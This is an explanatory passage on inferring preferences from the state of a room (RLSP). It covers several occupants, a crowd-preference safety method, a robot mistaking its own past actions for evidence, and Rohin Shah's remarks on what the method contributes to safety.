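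According to Skalse and colleagues, such ambiguity is harmless when every remaining reward function leads to the same result in the intended use. A household robot usually has a different task from Alice's, so it needs evidence from somewhere else. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity if each rules out reward functions the other can't. But they find that most kinds of data from one environment leave much the same ambiguities, so the robot may learn more from looking at Alice's uncarpeted hall than from looking longer at the same room.

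### Rooms shaped by several people

Lindner and Shah note that many people influence a realistic environment at once, and that each limits what the others can do. Their method and RLSP both assume a single person, and Lindner and Shah expect that environments with many people will require new algorithms.

Some of the likely errors follow from the single-person model. When damage is permanent, the least careful person has the most influence on the state the robot sees. Suppose four housemates always walk round a vase, and a fifth doesn't care and walks through it half the time. After the fifth has passed five times, the vase has only about a 3 per cent chance of being intact. The robot will probably find it broken and conclude that "Alice" didn't mind, although four of the five people did.

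When changes are easy to reverse, the state mostly reflects the preferences of whoever visits most often. If two people each set the blinds to their own liking whenever they come in, and one comes in three times as often, a robot that arrives at a random moment will find the blinds set that person's way three-quarters of the time. How often someone comes in is a poor measure of how much their wishes should count. A landlord who locks the thermostat has even more influence, since the temperature is then no evidence of what the tenants want.

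A compromise can misrepresent everyone's preferences. If one housemate wants a television in the living room and the other wants none in the house, they may agree to keep it in a cupboard. RLSP would infer a single person who likes televisions in cupboards, though neither housemate does. Previous residents can also mislead it, because they may have put a lot of effort into shelves and hooks that the present residents had no part in installing. If the robot knows what the place was like when Alice moved in, it can use that as the starting state. A shelf she left up then shows only that removing it wasn't worth the trouble.

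An obvious response is to look for preferences that people share. Shah and colleagues suggested this as a way to separate frame conditions from individual tasks. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, pursue a similar idea with a different kind of evidence, comparisons between pairs of behaviours by many users. They write the reward of a user $z$ as

$$r(s,a,z) = r_{\text{user}}(s,a,z) + r_{\text{share}}(s,a)$$

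All users' reward functions share a penalty $K$ for anything unsafe. If $K$ is large enough to outweigh everything else a user could gain over a whole trajectory, all users prefer any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. With unlimited data, a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons will then learn to rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

Such a model also absorbs some of the preferences that users don't share, especially when one user supplies most of the data. Lin and Brown prove that above a certain share of the comparisons, the model ranks all behaviours exactly as that user does. With $n$ trajectories, the threshold is

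$$\frac{n-1}{m+n}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of trajectories that this user ranks between any two on which the users disagree. With ten trajectories and $m=4$, for example, a user who provides more than 64 per cent of the data decides the whole ranking. In tests on two simulated movement tasks, one group provided ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward still favoured safe behaviour, but it also overrated whatever speed or direction the majority liked.

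Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. Their system first uses the comparisons to learn a range of skills that each suit some users. It then trains a second policy to choose among these skills for a new task, using only that task's reward. The skills should all be fairly safe because every user wanted safety. In Lin and Brown's tests, this greatly reduced safety violations without an explicit safety reward, and the system did about as well on the tasks as methods that had access to the true safety signal.

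This method would be hard to use for Alice's robot. Lin and Brown's system isn't given what each user wants, but its data shows which comparisons came from the same person. A living room has no such labels, and its state is the combined result of everyone's choices. The robot could compare several homes and protect whatever nearly all the households protect, but it would miss anything that matters only to the people it works for.

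### The robot's own traces

Once a robot has started work, the room also shows what the robot did. This creates a problem, which follows from RLSP's formula rather than from an experiment. In the worked example, an intact vase after two passes by Alice is evidence, by 3.4 to one, that she minds breakages rather than being indifferent to them. Suppose the robot accepts this and walks round the vase on ten passes of its own. If it then runs RLSP again with a horizon of 12 and treats all twelve passes as Alice's, the ratio rises to about 3,450 to one, even though Alice has done nothing more, because the robot has counted its own caution as hers.

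In this case the robot started with the right belief, but the same mistake can also make a wrong belief hard to correct. Suppose the robot puts Alice's mug in the cupboard, and she goes away for two weeks. In the earlier example, each morning's sighting favored the place where the mug was by four to one. If the robot forgets that it put the mug in the cupboard itself and treats the mornings as independent, fourteen sightings together favor the cupboard by more than 250 million to one. If Alice then came home and put the mug on her desk every day for a week, the robot would still believe she wanted it in the cupboard.

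The remedy is for the robot to keep a record of its actions and condition on them. Let $s_0$ be the state it found on arrival, $a^R$ its recorded actions since then and $s_n$ the present state. If only the robot has acted in the meantime,

$$p(s_n \mid \theta, a^R) = \sum_{s_0} p(s_0 \mid \theta)\, P(s_n \mid s_0, a^R)$$

The last factor describes how the robot's actions change the room, and it doesn't depend on Alice's weights $\theta$. The robot walked around the vase every time, so the vase is intact now if and only if it was intact when the robot arrived. The two probabilities are therefore still 0.85 and 0.25, and their ratio is still 3.4. If the robot remembers $s_0$, it can skip the sum.

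If Alice is active too, the calculation uses the choice rule for her steps and the record for the robot's. Including the robot's steps also prevents a less obvious error. Suppose the robot moves the vase out of the way whenever Alice comes in. Her passes no longer put the vase at risk, so its survival is no longer evidence that she is careful. A model that left out the robot's steps would still treat it as evidence.

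One robot with a good memory can easily keep such a record, but this becomes harder when a second robot or a cleaning service also works in the house, because the record would not include their actions. The robot then has to treat them as additional occupants with unknown aims, so it faces the same problems as in shared rooms.

### What the method was meant to contribute to safety

Some of these objections came up in the 2019 online discussion where Shah described the packing boxes. He wrote that an AI system should not simply maximize the reward it infers from the world. Without a good model of people's mistakes, it can't expect to do better than they did, so it should mostly leave things as they are.

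One reader was puzzled by the comparison with impact penalties. The reader thought the main purpose of those penalties was to prevent catastrophe, and asked which part of a system using RLSP would do that. Shah replied that this depended more on the rest of the system than on RLSP. He meant RLSP to prevent some bad outcomes and to learn more about people's preferences without asking more of them. It achieves some of the same things as impact penalties, but he did not intend it to replace them.

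When pressed, he imagined RLSP as part of an AI system that follows human norms and so does nothing too extreme, but he said RLSP solves none of the theoretical problems with building such a system. He thought the observation behind the method was important, but he couldn't explain how it would lead to safe AI.

The same reader asked how RLSP compares with inverse reinforcement learning on a large scale, such as from recordings of many people over months or years. Shah expected the recordings to do better over the same period because they contain far more data. The reader then suggested that RLSP might make up for this with a horizon that reaches further back, since extending it could take fewer resources than recording more. Shah still favoured the recordings because he thought small errors in RLSP's model of the world, its features or its list of possible actions would lead to large errors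 in the inferred reward, and that learning from recordings would probably be less sensitive to such errors.

He saw one possible advantage for RLSP. Its rewards tend to favour keeping the world as it is, so a system that maximized them might find fewer harmful ways to score well, even though they capture less of what people care about. He still expected both methods to give bad results if a system simply maximized the rewards they inferred. Recordings would at least show who did what and in which order, which would help with shared rooms and with people who are still learning, but they would not show whether Alice lets her plants die on purpose.
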